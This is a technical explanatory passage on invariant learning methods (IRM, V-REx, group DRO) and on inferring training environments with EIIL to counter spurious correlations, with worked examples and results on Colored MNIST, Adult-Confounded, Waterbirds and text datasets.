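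The method also worked on text. Choe and colleagues added a full stop or an exclamation mark to film-review sentences so that the punctuation predicted the sentiment label in training, with mismatch rates of 0.2 and 0.1. When they reversed the association at test time, a bag-of-words model reached 30.4% accuracy with ERM and 61.4% with IRMv1. The same model reached 61.5% when trained with the same label noise but without the added punctuation.

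Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, repeated the gap experiment with a more modern text model, training a linear classifier on top of a frozen DistilBERT. They inserted or induced spurious cues in Amazon book reviews, news articles and film plots. For two of their three types of cue, they fixed the average agreement between cue and label at 85% and widened the gap between environments. At a gap of zero, the environments are statistically identical and IRM reduces to ERM. A small gap was often enough for IRM to start discarding the cue, and its accuracy on data with the cue reversed tended to rise as the gap grew.

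In their main comparison, where the agreement for those two types was 70% in one environment and 90% in the other, IRM beat ERM on the reversed data in all nine combinations of dataset and cue type, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. It lost 2.2 to 11.7 points of accuracy on data like the training data. These results are encouraging for anyone whose environments differ only weakly, but the setting is favourable because the researchers built the environments around a known cue, balanced the classes, and trained only the last layer. A fully trained network has many more ways to satisfy the penalty while still relying on the cue.

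Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) are less optimistic in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, which tests IRM on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In most runs they held the cue's agreement with the label at 70% in one environment and 90% in the other, and changed how artificial the cue was, how many examples contained it and how much data there was. They did not vary the gap between the environments by itself.

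With a large language model (BERT) trained in full on real sentences containing an artificial cue, IRM scored 83.5% when the cue always misled, and ERM scored 79.2%. A model trained without the cue scored 88.9%. With a natural bias, in which the second sentence alone gives away the answer, IRM scored 65.1% on misleading examples and ERM scored 62.6%. With another natural bias, word overlap between the sentences, IRM led by about 1.5 points on a different measure (macro F1), well within the variation between runs. The same gap of 0.2 can therefore allow a large gain in one setting and almost none in another.

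The cue's frequency is part of the explanation. Dranker and colleagues found that IRM improved as more of the training examples contained the biased feature, and suggest that this gives the penalty more signal. This is consistent with the formulas above. If a share $\alpha$ of the examples carries the cue, the difference between the environments' average losses is multiplied by $\alpha$, and its square by $\alpha^2$. Word overlap marked about 52% of the examples, so the squared difference is roughly 27% of what the same gap would give if every example carried the cue.

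ERM did better than IRM on the natural biases when data were scarce. Some IRM runs collapsed to near-chance accuracy even on the training data. A penalty dominated by sampling noise could cause this by pushing a model towards a constant answer, but Dranker and colleagues did not establish the cause. They regard how to tune $\lambda$ to avoid the collapse as an open issue.

The groups must also differ in how the spurious feature relates to the label. Otherwise, even groups that look quite different give these methods no reason to reject it. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes a coloured digit task with two colours per label. In one test, the first and second colours of each label appeared in the ratio 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM, while a model that saw only grey images worked perfectly. If the two labels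 shared no colours, then colour identified the label with certainty in both environments and only the mix of colours changed, which would explain the result.

### A real gap and a chance gap of the same size

Suppose that colour agrees with the label one percentage point more often in one group of 25,000 images than in the other. A random split would produce a difference this large about once in 600 shuffles, but it could also be a real difference between two cameras. V-REx computes the same variance for the colour classifier, 0.000025, in both cases, so the variance cannot be used to tell them apart.

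With more data, we could distinguish a real gap from one that arose by chance. A real gap will appear again in another 25,000 images from each camera, give or take about 0.3 points. If the gap arose by chance, randomly assigning new images to the two groups will give a difference centred on zero. For the same reason, as the dataset grows, the penalty for a real gap approaches a fixed value, while the expected penalty for random groups falls towards zero.

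A difference between cameras may change the reliability of colour but not of shape, and that contrast lets V-REx and IRMv1 separate the two features. A random split disturbs every feature, including shape, by amounts that depend only on how noisy each one is. Reducing the penalty on random groups makes a model less sensitive to chance differences between those groups, and there is no reason to expect a future environment to differ in the same way.

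In the running example, with an average agreement of 85% and two groups of 25,000, a real gap must exceed about 0.22 percentage points for any $\beta$ to favour shape in expectation. Below that, the real part of colour's penalty does not outweigh the extra sampling noise of shape. At a gap of one point, V-REx favours shape once $\beta$ exceeds about 4,200, and at five points once it exceeds about 160. A small real difference between environments can therefore be enough if the groups are large and the penalty weight is high. If the groups are random, a higher penalty weight only amplifies the noise.

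## Inferring environments with EIIL, step by step

A useful partition of the pooled digits would separate the images whose colour agrees with the label from those whose colour disagrees. Building it doesn't require knowing that colour is the problem, because a model trained by ERM has usually learned to use colour already, and its mistakes show where colour misleads. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), the method of Creager and colleagues, uses such a model's behaviour to sort the training examples into groups, then trains a second model on those groups. In *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, Creager (2023) presents EIIL as a way to exploit ERM's tendency to learn shortcuts.

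### The procedure

EIIL starts with a *reference model* $\tilde\Phi$, usually trained by ERM on all the data. Its parameters then stay frozen.

The next stage searches for the partition on which this frozen model violates invariance most. Trying every partition of 50,000 images is impossible, so EIIL gives each example $i$ a soft assignment $q_i(e)$, the probability that it belongs to environment $e$. With two environments, this is one number $q_i$ for the first and $1-q_i$ for the second. The risk in an environment becomes a weighted sum,

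$$\tilde R_e(\Phi, q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell\big(\Phi(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples. This quantity changes smoothly with $q$, so gradient methods can adjust the assignments. They maximise the IRMv1 penalty of the reference model:

$$q^* = \arg\max_q \ \sum_{e} \big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, \tilde R_e(w \cdot \tilde\Phi,\, q)\big\rVert^2$$

The average risk, the other term of IRMv1, plays no part here, because the aim is to violate invariance whatever the risk.

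Finally, EIIL draws a hard partition from the probabilities, discards the reference model and trains a new model from scratch with an invariant learner such as IRM. For a two-class problem in which the model has a single output, the whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
train a reference model on all data with ERM, then freeze it
z[i] = reference model's output for example i
g[i] = z[i] * (sigmoid(z[i]) - y[i])      # y[i] is 0 or 1
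u[i] = a random number                    # one parameter per example

repeat T times:
    q  = sigmoid(u)
    G1 = mean(q * g)
    G2 = mean((1 - q) * g)
    change u to increase G1^2 + G2^2

put example i in environment 1 with probability q[i], else in 2
train a new model from scratch on the two environments
```

*Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) describes EIIL as a min-max problem in which one stage assigns environment labels to the data to maximise the penalty, and the other trains a model to minimise the loss given those labels. EIIL runs each stage once. Creager and colleagues also tried alternating between the stages, as in training generative adversarial networks, but saw no benefit. Alternating also makes it hard to ensure that the final model is invariant across all the environments found during training.

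### The worst split for a colour model

Proposition 1 in the EIIL paper gives the answer to the search when the reference model is as biased as it can be. The proof measures the violation of invariance by the *group sufficiency gap*, a quantity from research on algorithmic fairness:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S(X), e_1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S(X), e_2]\,\big|\,\Big]$$

Here $S(X)$ is the model's output. The gap measures how far apart the average labels are for examples that receive the same output in different environments. With labels 0 and 1, it cannot exceed 1.

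Suppose the reference model uses only a binary spurious feature, such as colour, and that environment 1 contains the examples on which that feature agrees with the label, while environment 2 contains the rest. Every red image then has label 1 in environment 1 and label 0 in environment 2, and the labels are reversed for green images. For each colour, the average label differs by 1 between the environments, so the gap is 1, the largest any partition can give. The proposition also holds in the other direction, in that if the environments are defined by this agreement, a model that uses only the spurious feature has the largest possible gap.

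The hand-made environments of Colored MNIST fall far short of this. Their gap is only 0.1, the difference in average label between A and B for either colour. Creager and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's environments are not the most informative ones for learning to ignore colour, which is why inferring new ones can help even when a dataset comes with its own.

Once the data are split by whether the spurious feature agrees with the label, a representation that ignores that feature should satisfy the invariance constraint. It does on Colored MNIST, because whether the colour agrees is random and independent of the digit and the class. It may not on other datasets. Suppose colour agreed with the label on 95% of the images with label 1 and 75% of those with label 0. The average would still be 85%, but label 1 would make up only a sixth of the environment where colour disagrees. Among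 images whose shape indicates label 1, about 79% would have that label in the environment where colour agrees and 38% in the other. IRM would then penalise shape as well, though less than colour. V-REx would not, since shape would still be wrong on 25% of the images in both environments.

### How the search sorts the examples

In the pseudocode, $g_i$ is the derivative of example $i$'s loss with respect to the output scale. Scaling up a wrong answer raises the loss and scaling up a right one lowers it, so $g_i$ is positive when the reference model gets the example wrong and negative when it gets it right.

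Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the gradients of the two soft environments, as in the pseudocode. Raising $q_i$ by a small amount changes the objective at the rate

$$\frac{2}{N}\,(G_1 - G_2)\, g_i$$

If $G_1$ starts out larger than $G_2$, the first step moves the misclassified examples towards environment 1 and the correctly classified ones towards environment 2. This widens the difference between $G_1$ and $G_2$, so later steps move the examples the same way. The search ends with all the misclassified examples in one environment, and the random start decides only which one. The start must be random because if every $q_i$ began at one half, $G_1$ and $G_2$ would be equal and the $q_i$ would not change.

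No other assignment scores higher, because the two gradients always add up to the reference model's overall gradient. With that total fixed, the sum of their squares is largest when one environment holds all the positive contributions and the other holds all the negative ones. So for two classes and a single scale factor, the search is a slow way to separate the reference model's errors from its correct answers.

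Squaring the norm in the objective removes a flat region where the search can stall. Creager and colleagues use the plain norm in their pseudocode and the squared norm in their proof. With the plain norm, while $G_1$ and $G_2$ have the same sign, the sum of their absolute values equals the size of the overall gradient whatever the assignments are, so the search has no direction to follow. A random initialization can easily start in this region unless the reference model's overall gradient is almost exactly zero.

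EIIL divides by $N$ rather than by the size of each environment, which gives very small environments almost no weight. If it divided by environment size, a partition could reach a high penalty by isolating the few examples on which the reference model is most confidently wrong.

### Splitting by errors directly

One can skip the search and compare the reference model's predictions with the labels. Creager and colleagues derived this shortcut differently. They bin the examples by the reference model's output, so that all examples in a bin have roughly the same prediction. Within each bin, the average labels of the two environments differ most if one environment takes all the examples with label 1 and the other takes all those with label 0.

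This rule doesn't specify which environment gets which label in each bin. Assigning label 1 to the same environment in every bin splits the data by class, which is useless for invariant learning. Swapping the two environments in the bins where the model predicts 0 gives the error split instead. Both splits violate the invariance constraint as much as possible, but only the error split also maximises the gradient penalty computed over all the data at once.

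When the reference model is very confident, only two bins contain any examples. Creager and colleagues found this on Colored MNIST, where their binning rule was effectively error splitting and gave the same test accuracy as the gradient search, within the variation between runs. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the gradient search brought no improvement. Binning consistently reproduced the error split there, so they used error splitting, the simpler rule, for the 269,038 training comments.

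Splitting the images by the reference model's errors gives the same groups as splitting them by colour agreement if the model's answer follows colour on every image. The model can still use shape to set its confidence, since even the most accurate rule on the pooled digits follows colour whenever the two cues conflict. A trained network comes close to following colour on every image. The reference network was right on 86.3% of the training images, compared with 85.0% for a rule hard-coded to use only colour.

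With more than two classes, the gradient search and the shortcut can group examples differently. Scaling up the model's outputs on a misclassified example lowers the loss if the true class scored a close second and the remaining classes scored much lower, so the search may group these examples with the correctly classified ones.

### The running example under inferred environments

A perfect colour reference splits the 50,000 pooled images into one environment of 42,500 (20,000 from A and 22,500 from B) and another of 7,500 (5,000 from A and 2,500 from B). Colour predicts the label correctly for every image in the first environment and for none in the second. Shape predicts it incorrectly for a quarter of the images in each.

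| | Hand-made (A and B) | Split by colour agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 25,000 and 25,000 | 42,500 and 7,500 |
| Risk of the colour classifier | 0.20 and 0.10 | 0 and 1 |
| Risk of the shape classifier | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Sufficiency gap of colour | 0.1 | 1 |
| Variance of colour's risks | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Mean squared gradient of colour (IRMv1) | 0.0075 | 1.12 |
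| $\beta$ above which V-REx selects shape, environments weighted equally | 40 | none needed |
| $\beta$ above which V-REx selects shape, environments weighted by size | 40 | 0.4 |

The last two rows depend on how the code averages the risks. If it takes the mean over environments, colour has an average risk of 0.5 and a penalised risk of $0.5 + 0.25\,\beta$, while shape has 0.25. Shape wins at any $\beta$, including zero. If the code takes the average over all images, colour's risk is 0.15 again, and V-REx selects shape when

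$$0.15 + 0.25\,\beta > 0.25, \quad \text{that is, when } \beta > 0.4$$

The threshold is a hundredth of the earlier one because the gap between colour's two risks is ten times as large and the variance grows with the square of that gap. For the colour network whose confidence is lowered to reduce the penalty, the threshold likewise falls from about 45 to about 0.45.

The new partition also makes group DRO switch from colour to shape, because colour's worst risk is now 1.

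These figures assume that every image is placed in the right environment. If the search stops early, with $q_i$ at 0.9 for the images on which colour agrees and 0.1 for the others, sampling from these probabilities sends 4,250 of the agreeing images into the smaller environment, where they make up nearly 40% of the images. Colour's risk becomes 0.02 in the larger environment and 0.61 in the smaller one, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.59. Assigning each image to its more probable environment would keep the gap at 1. If the search runs until the probabilities reach 0 or 1, sampling gives the same partition as this rule.

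### Small environments count for more

In the equal-weight case, a model that minimises the loss without any penalty will use shape, because the loss reweights the examples. IRMv1 adds up the environments' average losses, so an example in environment $e$ has weight $1/n_e$. In the running example, an image on which colour misleads counts 5.7 times as much as one on which it helps. In the reweighted data, colour agrees with the label exactly half the time, so it carries no information about the label.

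Creager and colleagues separated the effect of this reweighting from that of the invariance penalty on Adult-Confounded, a version of a US census dataset in which race and sex predict income in training but mislead at test time. With the penalty weight set to zero, EIIL lost about 11 points of test accuracy but stayed far ahead of IRM trained on random environments. Attributing a gain from EIIL to invariance therefore requires the same comparison. Creager and colleagues also point out that Liu and co-workers independently proposed splitting the data by ERM's errors, then training an ordinary classifier with a fixed extra weight on one group. EIIL adds the invariance penalty to that method.

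The weights can become extreme. Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, has 4,795 training images, and 95% of them show a bird on its typical background. A perfect split by background agreement would leave 240 images in one environment, each counting 19 times as much as an image in the other. Only 56 of the 240 show waterbirds on land. A large network can memorise so few images and still use the background for all the others. Its training risk is then close to zero in both environments, which satisfies V-REx and IRMv1.

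### Settings and cost

| Dataset | Reference model | Inference | Final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | small network, 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps, learning rate 0.001 | IRM |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50, 1 epoch | 20,000 steps, learning rate 0.01 | group DRO, 300 epochs |
| Adult-Confounded | small network | same as Colored MNIST | IRM, penalty only in the last 500 steps |
| CivilComments | DistilBERT, up to 5 epochs | error split | group DRO |

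The length of reference training needs more thought than any other setting. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues trained the reference model for one pass over the data and found that longer training gave worse results. They suspect that ERM learns easy features such as background colour first, so an early model performs very differently on typical and atypical images, and that this difference shrinks with more training. Fully trained ERM reached 100% training accuracy on Waterbirds. If a model makes no training errors, one side of the error split is empty, and the gradient search would put every image in the same environment.

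Training accuracy is therefore a quick check before running the inference. If it is close to 100%, one can stop training the reference model earlier, or train it on part of the data and sort examples it has not seen. Memorisation is only one source of trouble, though, because EIIL needs a reference model whose errors come from the spurious feature. On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues chose the reference model's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. The search selected a classifier that predicts the same class for every comment, so splitting the comments by its errors split them by class.

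The number of inference steps needed depends on the learning rate. With Adam, the optimiser used on Colored MNIST, a parameter whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by roughly the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand steps shift each $u_i$ by about 1. If the starting values come from a standard normal distribution, about 16% of the examples would then still be on the wrong side of zero. Ten thousand steps move nearly all of them across. Examples that the reference model classifies correctly with near certainty can move more slowly because their $g_i$ is almost zero, and a few of them in the smaller environment dilute it.

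Creager and colleagues used two environments throughout. The squared objective gives no reason to use more, because it is highest when one environment holds all the errors and another holds all the correct answers, so a third would be empty. Methods that cluster examples can produce any number of environments, but the more they produce, the fewer examples each one holds. *Coping with Change* (2023), which trains classifiers to distinguish closely related categories such as species, tried a partitioning method called Decorr and found that with many environments it did not improve results, or made them worse. The paper suggests that this may be because each environment had too few images.

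Inferring environments adds little computing time on large problems. The reference model's outputs do not change, so they can be computed and stored in one pass over the data, and each search step then uses only one number per example. On a Tesla P100 graphics card, ten runs on Colored MNIST took 6.6 minutes with EIIL and 2.2 minutes with IRM. On Waterbirds, where the final training takes up most of the running time, EIIL took 4.737 hours, 0.4% longer than the 4.716 hours for group DRO alone. With error splitting, the only extra computation is for the reference model.

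### Passing the split to V-REx or IB-IRM

The final stage accepts any learner that takes environments as input. Creager and colleagues tested IRM and group DRO and left other choices to future work. They mention that Ahmed and colleagues used environments from EIIL with a penalty that matches average predictions within each class, on a task similar to Waterbirds. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) used EIIL's environments to train IRMv1 and C-VIRMv1, its own variant for environments that arrive one after another. On Colored MNIST, C-VIRMv1 did better than IRMv1 with the same environments. So the split is useful for learners other than the one whose penalty produced it, although IRMv1 and C-VIRMv1 are both closely related to IRM.

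V-REx also penalizes differences in risk between environments. This does no harm in the running example, because a classifier that uses shape has the same risk in each environment. But an environment made of a model's errors tends to contain examples that are hard to classify, so even a classifier that uses only the invariant features may have a higher risk there.

Suppose half the images in a modified Colored MNIST are blurred. Shape agrees with the label on 95% of the sharp images and 55% of the blurred ones, and colour agrees with it on 95% of the sharp images and 75% of the blurred ones. Overall, shape still agrees with the label on 75% of images and colour on 85%. If we split the images by whether colour agrees with the label, blurred images make up five sixths of the smaller environment and 44% of the larger one. The shape classifier's risk is now 0.38 in the smaller environment and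 0.23 in the larger one.

IRM can handle this difference. A shape model that assigns 95% confidence on sharp images and 55% on blurred ones is correctly calibrated in both environments, so its IRMv1 penalty is zero. V-REx still penalises it because its risk differs between the two environments. With risks weighted by size, the shape model has a lower penalised risk than the colour model once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.41. Above about 41, however, a random classifier has a lower penalised risk than the shape model, because its risk is 0.5 in both environments and its penalty is therefore zero. A $\beta$ just large enough for the hand-made environments A and B would be close to this upper limit.

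Mislabelled examples are a problem for both methods. Suppose that in a set of animal photographs, 5% of the labels are wrong at random and the background matches the true animal on 95% of the images. A reference model that uses only the background disagrees with the label on 9.5% of the images, and half of those have a wrong label and a typical background. A classifier that always recognises the animal then has a risk of 0.5 in the environment made up of these disagreements and 0.003 in the other. V-REx penalises it for the unequal risks, and with size-weighted risks it scores worse than random guessing when $\beta$ exceeds about 7. IRM also penalises it, because the right confidence is 50% in one environment and 99.7% in the other.

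Colored MNIST cannot reveal this weakness, even though a quarter of its labels are wrong. Its colours are based on the labels after flipping, so the wrong labels are spread evenly over the inferred environments. In real datasets the background usually doesn't depend on the annotator's label, so wrong labels can collect in the smaller environment. Before using V-REx on an error split, it is therefore worth checking a sample of that environment for wrong labels and unreadable examples.

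With IB-IRM, the split affects the invariance penalty and the weight of each example's loss, but not a bottleneck term computed on the pooled data. *Coping with Change* shows that inferred environments can be combined with a joint IRM and information-bottleneck objective, but it infers them by soft k-means clustering of the images' features, not with EIIL.

The information bottleneck suits noise-free data, but a well-trained reference model may make no errors on such data, which leaves EIIL little basis for sorting examples into environments. Stopping the reference model's training early is the obvious way to use both methods on clean data, as long as the model learns the spurious feature first.

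## How random, inferred and hand-made environments compare in experiments

Creager and colleagues compared random and inferred environments on Adult-Confounded, their altered version of a US census dataset. IRM's test accuracy was 17.6% with random environments and 79.8% with environments inferred by EIIL. Most of this difference comes from the reweighting that unequal environments cause, and the rest from the invariance penalty.

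### The census experiment

The original dataset, UCI Adult, contains 48,842 records from 1994, and the task is to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000. Creager and colleagues divide the people into four subgroups by sex and race (Black or non-Black). In the original training data, the share of high earners ranges from 6% among Black women to 31% among non-Black men. To make Adult-Confounded, they resample the records so that this share is 94% in both male subgroups and 6% in both female subgroups in the training set, and the reverse in the test set.

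Race is also used in the construction, but it adds no information about income once a person's sex is known. A rule that predicts a high income for every man and a low one for every woman is right on 94% of the training records and 6% of the test records. Sex therefore has the same role as colour in Colored MNIST, but it predicts the training labels even more reliably.

| Environments and penalty | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
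|---|---|---|
| Inferred by EIIL, with the IRMv1 penalty | 68.7 ± 1.7 | 79.8 ± 1.1 |
| Inferred by EIIL, without the penalty | 78.6 ± 2.0 | 69.2 ± 2.8 |
| Random, with the IRMv1 penalty | 94.7 ± 0.1 | 17.6 ± 1.6 |

In the second row, the partition affects training only by giving the smaller environment's examples more weight. This reweighting alone raises test accuracy by 51.6 points over random environments, and the penalty adds another 10.6, so reweighting accounts for 83% of the total gain.

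The share is similar with ERM as the starting point. In their main comparison on this dataset, Creager and colleagues report 31.1% test accuracy for ERM and 78.8% for EIIL. The reweighted model scores about 38 points higher than ERM. They also tested adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), in which a second model chooses a weight for every training example. ARL reached 61.3%, less than EIIL's weights achieved even without the penalty.

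IRM on random environments scored 13.5 points below ERM, which is odd because the two should behave almost identically. Creager and colleagues do not explain the gap. In the main comparison, each method kept the best of 20 randomly drawn settings, judged on test data. For ERM, this procedure favours settings whose models fit the training data less closely and therefore rely less on sex. It is unclear whether the random control had its own search, so the gap is weak evidence that random environments do harm.

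### What the penalty changed

The training and test sets mix the same kinds of people in opposite proportions, which makes it possible to work out where each model is right. Let $h$ be a model's accuracy on people whose income fits the sex rule, and $k$ its accuracy on everyone else. Then

$$\text{training accuracy} = 0.94\,h + 0.06\,k, \qquad \text{test accuracy} = 0.06\,h + 0.94\,k$$

This assumes that the model treats new records like similar training records, which would be false if it had memorised many of the training records. Solving for $h$ and $k$ gives the following estimates.

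| Environments and penalty | Income fits the sex rule ($h$) | Income contradicts it ($k$) | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred, with the penalty | 68% | 81% | 74% |
| Inferred, without the penalty | 79% | 69% | 74% |
| Random, with the penalty | 100% | 12% | 56% |

With random environments, the model is right about almost everyone who fits the rule but only 12% of those who don't. Reweighting raises accuracy on the second group to 69%. Adding the penalty raises it to 81%, but lowers accuracy on people who fit the rule by almost as much. The penalty improves overall test accuracy by 10.6 points only because 94% of the test records contradict the rule. In a population where sex and income were unrelated, the models with and without the penalty would be about equally accurate.

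The penalised model may have overcorrected and started to treat being male as a sign of a low income. Or it may ignore sex and predict high incomes less often. About two thirds of the people in UCI Adult are men, so most of those who contradict the rule are men with low incomes. Predicting fewer high incomes would raise accuracy on them and lower it on men with high incomes. Accuracy figures for each combination of sex and income would show which explanation is right.

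Creager and colleagues offer some evidence that the model relies less on the subgroups. They plotted the share of high earners against the model's confidence for each subgroup. The curves were closer together for EIIL than for ARL, though still noisy. EIIL's confidence also matched the test labels better. Its accuracy depended somewhat on how many training steps included the penalty, and the 10.6 points were measured with the penalty in only the last 500 steps.

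When a test set reverses the spurious feature, a model can score well while still relying on that feature. On Colored MNIST, Creager and colleagues tried learning from failure (LFF), which trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and weights examples by comparing the two models' losses. With its default setting, LFF reached 90.0% accuracy at test and 15.0% in training. No rule based on shape can exceed 75%, and the LFF model had learned to give the opposite of the answer that colour suggests.

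### Inferred against hand-made environments

Colored MNIST comes with hand-made environments, so it allows a comparison between inferred and hand-made environments that Adult-Confounded does not. Creager and colleagues trained the final model with IRM on both partitions, using the default settings from the original IRM experiment. The figures are means and standard deviations over ten runs.

| Model | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
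|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.3 ± 0.1 | 13.8 ± 0.6 |
| IRM, hand-made environments | 71.1 ± 0.8 | 65.5 ± 2.3 |
| IRM, EIIL environments from an ERM reference | 73.7 ± 0.5 | 68.4 ± 2.7 |
| IRM, EIIL environments from a pure colour rule | 75.9 ± 0.4 | 68.0 ± 1.2 |
| Network that sees only grey images | 75.3 ± 0.1 | 72.6 ± 0.6 |

EIIL's lead of 2.9 points over the hand-made environments is about two and a half times its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* repeats the comparison, also with ten runs, and finds almost no difference for IRMv1, which reaches 67.5% accuracy with the hand-made environments and 68.0% with EIIL's. C-VIRMv1 reaches 66.6% with the hand-made environments and 68.4% with EIIL's. So inferred environments do at least as well as the hand-made ones on this dataset, and any advantage they have is small.

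The result was weaker than one might expect, given that a perfect split by colour agreement has ten times the sufficiency gap of the hand-made environments. Replacing the ERM reference with a rule that uses only colour did not change the average test accuracy, so misplaced images are unlikely to explain the remaining difference in accuracy from the grey-image network. The settings are a more likely cause. In the running example, the colour model's IRMv1 penalty is about 150 times larger under the perfect split than in environments A and B, so there is little reason to expect one penalty weight to suit both.

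Other methods of inferring groups do not always produce the same result. GEORGE, which clusters a reference model's outputs within each class and passes the clusters to group DRO, reached only 12.8% on Colored MNIST, slightly below ERM. A useful environment on this dataset has to contain both labels, and Creager and colleagues suspect that GEORGE fails because each of its clusters contains only one.

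They also ran a regression much like the one from the IRM paper, with causes and effects as inputs. They measured error as the squared distance between the learned and correct coefficients. On the causal inputs, ERM had an error of 0.83, IRM with hand-made environments 0.67 and IRM with EIIL's environments 0.15. The errors on the other inputs were nearly the same. EIIL's average error was by far the lowest, but its standard deviation over five runs was 0.185, larger than the average, so at least one run must have gone much worse than the others.

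### How much data the inferred split needs

Neither of these studies trained IRM on random halves of Colored MNIST. The closest comparison is a second experiment in *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization*, which trains on images from a single environment where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time. Without EIIL, IRMv1 treats all the images as one group, so its penalty has no groups to compare. With EIIL, IRMv1 trains on two groups inferred from the same images. The paper varies the number of images and reports averages over five runs.

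| Training images | Images on which colour misleads (about) | Test accuracy, one group (%) | Test accuracy, EIIL (%) | Training accuracy, EIIL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 95.5 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 12.7 | 27.8 | 92.6 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 10.5 | 29.6 | 91.6 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10.1 | 42.9 | 85.3 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 10.1 | 57.4 | 77.2 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 9.7 | 67.2 | 73.9 |

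With 50,000 images, EIIL raises test accuracy from 9.7% to 67.2%, although the data come from a single environment. With 1,000 images, it gives no improvement. The training accuracies suggest that memorisation is the reason. A network that uses only shape can get at most about 75% of the training labels right, and one that uses only colour about 90%. At 1,000 images the network reached 95.5%, so it must have memorised some of the images whose colour predicts the wrong label. The reference model probably did the same, which would also have ruined the split into environments.

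Test accuracy was still below 50% with about 1,000 misleading images, far more than the 240 atypical photographs in the Waterbirds training set. But these networks learned from scratch. The Waterbirds experiments start from a network already trained on a large image collection, and such a network should need fewer examples.

### Photographs and text, with group DRO as the learner

On Waterbirds and CivilComments, Creager and colleagues passed the inferred environments to group DRO, so these results are evidence about the partition but provide hardly any about IRM's penalty. They measured worst-group accuracy and used group DRO with real group labels as the oracle, or upper reference point.

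On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 60.3% for ERM, 78.7% for EIIL and 84.6% for the oracle, so EIIL closed about three quarters of the gap between ERM and the oracle. Average accuracy barely changed, from 97.3% for ERM to 96.9% for EIIL. The paper does not report the spread over repeated runs for this dataset.

On CivilComments, the worst-group figures were 61.6 ± 1.3% for ERM, 67.0 ± 2.4% for EIIL and 69.8 ± 2.4% for the oracle. The reference model here split the comments by class, so the EIIL figure is that of group DRO with the class labels as environments. The 5.4-point improvement over ERM shows that giving more weight to the class with the higher loss helps on CivilComments, but not that EIIL found any useful structure. Anyone with class labels could have formed the same groups without a reference model.

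*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) collects results for the same combination of EIIL and group DRO on five datasets: Waterbirds, CivilComments, CelebA (celebrity portraits), UrbanCars (pictures of cars) and MultiNLI (sentence pairs for natural language inference).

| Dataset | ERM (%) | Group DRO, EIIL environments (%) | Group DRO, real group labels (%) |
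|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 77.2 ± 1.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.4 ± 2.3 | 81.7 ± 0.8 | 88.9 |
| UrbanCars | 18.7 ± 2.0 | 76.5 ± 2.6 | 73.1 |
| CivilComments | 61.2 ± 3.6 | 67.0 ± 2.4 | 69.9 |
| MultiNLI | 64.8 ± 1.9 | 61.2 ± 0.5 | 77.7 |

The Waterbirds figure for EIIL is close to the original one, but the figures it is compared with are higher, so EIIL closes only 43% of the gap between ERM and the oracle here. Many of the numbers in this table come from earlier papers that tuned their models differently, and on Waterbirds such differences matter nearly as much as the choice of method. The CivilComments result was almost certainly copied from earlier work rather than replicated, since it matches Creager and colleagues' result to the last digit, including the standard deviation and the average accuracy.

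UrbanCars contains two spurious features, and the group labels cover only one of them. Group DRO with those labels therefore protects the model against only the labelled feature. EIIL instead starts from the reference model's errors, which reflect every shortcut that model has learned, and this probably explains why EIIL outperforms the oracle.

On MultiNLI, EIIL performed worse than ERM. Except for ERM, all the methods in the table that train without group labels still used them on validation data to choose settings, so even the good results are optimistic for someone who has no group labels at all.

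### How well EIIL separates the minority groups

Ghaznavi and colleagues also measured how far EIIL's partition separated the minority group from the rest of each class. For each class, they calculated what share of the examples in each of EIIL's two environments came from the minority group, such as waterbirds on land. The *group shift* is the absolute difference between the two shares. It is 100 percentage points if one environment contains the whole minority group and the other contains the rest of the class, and close to zero for a random split of a large dataset.

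An inferred split that is far from perfect can still give an invariant learner a much stronger signal than a reasonable hand-made one. On the datasets with spurious correlations, EIIL's environments had an average group shift of 28.7 points, compared with 10 points between environments A and B of Colored MNIST. If the gap between A and B were 28.7 points and the average agreement stayed at 85%, V-REx would select shape when $\beta$ was above about 5, rather than above 40.

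The group shift was smaller on the text datasets. It was 0.8 points for the CivilComments class that contains a minority group, and 1.1 and 1.9 points for two of the MultiNLI classes. These environments are hardly better than random ones at separating the minority groups. Ghaznavi and colleagues point out that the attributes defining the groups in these datasets do not predict the label well. A trained model's output is therefore unlikely to depend much on them, and EIIL uses only that output.

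This fits the poor result on MultiNLI, but with a random partition, group DRO would have performed about as well as ERM, not worse. EIIL's environments there presumably still separate hard examples from easy ones, so group DRO would give more weight to the hard ones, some of which may be mislabeled.

Ghaznavi and colleagues wanted environments for choosing between models, not for training, so they ran EIIL on held-out validation data with a fully trained reference model. Creager and colleagues ran it on the training data and, on Waterbirds, used a reference model that had seen each image once. They report that most of the atypical birds ended up in the same inferred environment, so the separation in their training runs may well have been greater than 28.7 points.

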